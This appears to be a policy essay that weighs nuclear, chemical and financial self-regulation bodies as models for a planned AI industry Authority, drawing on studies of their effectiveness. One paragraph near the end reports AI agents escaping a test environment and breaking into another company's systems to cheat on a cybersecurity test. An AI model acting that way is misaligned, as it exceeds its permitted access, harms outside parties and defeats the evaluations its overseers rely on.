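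INPO sends about twenty people to inspect each nuclear plant every two years. A third are its permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spend two weeks on site and several more weeks on preparation and review. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

Once a year INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and reads out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. A bad grade embarrasses the executive and also costs the company money, because the companies' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

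INPO shares a plant's grade only with the company and the people in this room. But if it finds serious problems at a plant, it notifies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close the plant.

Rees judged INPO a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the organization. The title refers to the companies' fear that one more accident anywhere could end nuclear power everywhere. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the oil spill commission credited INPO with part of a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. The evidence doesn't support giving INPO more credit than that, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and every nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare.

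The later record is less favorable. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only three-eighths of an inch of steel lining still held back the coolant, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014). GAO called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. It took years to develop, so both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant while it was happening. An NRC task force blamed the plant, the industry and the NRC itself for not learning from earlier experience.

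Nuclear companies have also been uneven in keeping commitments that INPO does not inspect. They voluntarily adopted guidelines for managing severe accidents, in place of an NRC rule. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, an NRC task force found that plants were applying the guidelines inconsistently.

Coal ash is a rough comparison from the same industry. Electricity companies that had opposed rules on this toxic waste drew up a voluntary plan, and the federal government backed away from regulating it, according to the National Commission. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants that INPO and the NRC inspected. One accident is weak evidence, but the comparison is stronger because the same owner worked under both systems.

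### Responsible Care: membership without penalties

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and more than a hundred management practices. Every member had to adopt it, but each set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

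*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the association reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. Federal law requires factories in both groups to report their toxic emissions, which made the comparison possible. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

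Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members. Some estimates showed members improving more slowly, but that result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. This stricter test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it does not establish whether membership did harm, but it does make a benefit unlikely, at least for emissions.

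The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990 than before, while members' pace did not change. King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked partly as a "smoke screen" because outsiders could no longer easily tell careful members from careless ones, so the careless ones felt less pressure.

The evidence is better for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per hundred plants, a 69% reduction. A second method also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

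A plausible reason Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion at one plant makes the news and frightens people about every chemical company, whereas few people notice slightly high emissions. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. Members therefore had a strong interest in preventing each other's accidents, but a much weaker interest in reducing each other's routine pollution.

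### What outside certification added

From 2005, the association required its members to hire accredited outside auditors. King told the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme. He also named impartial checking as a feature of effective self-regulation.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other plants. It found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 plants.

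This may be because of what the auditors were checking. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, also by Vidovic and colleagues, certification requires a company to have a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals. It does not set a level of emissions, so a plant with high emissions could still pass if its paperwork was in order.

The audits under the Joint Commitment have the same weakness, because each company decides what its controls are meant to do. The chemical industry's record suggests that such audits may change little unless someone outside the company also sets the result it must achieve.

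### How well AI companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

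The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this measure.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may guard its model weights well but not disclose how. Some points were also easy to earn. All sixteen companies earned one for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the government's AI safety consortium. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the questions on labelling AI-generated media. Some promises, such as "protecting children", were so vague that Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as keeping them.

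When nobody is assigned to judge whether companies have kept their promises, disputes can go unresolved, as one did over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its first safety report on it about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking promises it had made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

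The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, its four founders plus Amazon and Meta, took the top six places in the ranking. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Selection is a better explanation than Forum membership for most of that 33-point gap. The founders were large, closely watched developers with staff to write safety reports, and they would probably have outscored the other companies anyway. Membership did directly earn some companies one of the thirty available points, for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, but that adds only about three percentage points. King and Lenox could follow companies over several years, whereas Wang and colleagues observed them only once, which cannot show whether any improved after joining.

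The Forum mostly publishes guidance, including technical reports on how to put frontier AI frameworks into practice. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. These efforts could spread good methods, as Responsible Care's workshops were meant to. But the Forum publishes no grades for its members and has announced no penalty for those that break their promises, so it resembles early Responsible Care far more than INPO.

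### What the planned Authority has in common with each

| Body | Penalty | Who checks members | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Fines, expulsion from the trade | Its own staff | SEC |
| INPO | Bad grades, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Staff and peers from other plants | NRC |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Expulsion from the association, not used | Members themselves | None for its codes |
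| Responsible Care, after 2005 | Expulsion from the association | Hired auditors of management systems | None for its codes |
| Frontier Model Forum | None announced | Nobody | None |
| Planned Authority | None announced | Auditors it approves, perhaps its own testers | None planned |

The Authority's founders have taken FINRA's name as a model, but the Authority has no statute like the one that makes FINRA membership compulsory. A company that disliked a ruling could leave and go on selling its models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against such a body, according to Scripps News, so at least one large developer might never join. Unless leaving carried some penalty, strict standards would drive away the companies that most need them. If the Authority loosened its standards to keep those companies, it would attract others that want membership to look respectable,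 as Responsible Care seems to have done.

Congress could make membership compulsory, but INPO's example suggests other ways to discourage developers from leaving. Insurers could charge more to cover a developer that had failed an inspection, and government departments could refuse to buy its models.

Peer inspection would be harder to copy. A nuclear company can lend an engineer to inspect a plant in another state because the two companies hardly compete. OpenAI would not want a Google engineer studying its unreleased models for two weeks, and the arrangement would also raise competition-law concerns. The Authority would need its own inspectors, or auditors whose income does not depend on the companies they audit.

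The small number of founders is an advantage. Suppose policing a careless member costs 6 and saves the industry an expected loss of 30. With three members, each stands to lose 10, so any one of them would gain by paying for it alone. With 150 members, each stands to lose only 0.2, so each waits for another to pay. Nuclear power had only 26 operating companies when the oil spill commission reported, and the Authority would begin with three.

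This reasoning assumes that one company's failure hurts the others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. If the public had blamed the whole industry, Anthropic and Google would have had good reason to demand better controls at OpenAI. But customers can leave OpenAI for Anthropic, which they could not do when their local electricity company ran a bad reactor. One AI company's failure therefore hurts the others only if it is bad enough to bring new laws or frighten the public away from AI altogether, and rivals may profit from lesser failures.

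King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, attribute much of INPO's success to the NRC, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". No American agency could fill that role for AI yet, because CAISI, the federal testing centre, cannot block a release. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model and fine its developer, so the Authority could in principle report serious failures to it. Three American companies would probably be reluctant to set up such reporting, given how the US government has reacted to European fines.

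INPO's secrecy also depends on the NRC. Executives may speak more frankly when their plants' grades are kept confidential, and the public loses less from this secrecy because the NRC publishes its own inspection reports. If the Authority kept its test results private, Americans would have no comparable public record.

Researchers would need such a record to find out whether the Authority worked. King and Lenox wrote that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible, because nobody collects the data. A similar study of AI companies would need incident counts for both members and non-members, from a source the Authority does not control. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the state's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymous, so researchers will not be able to tell which incidents happened at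 member companies.
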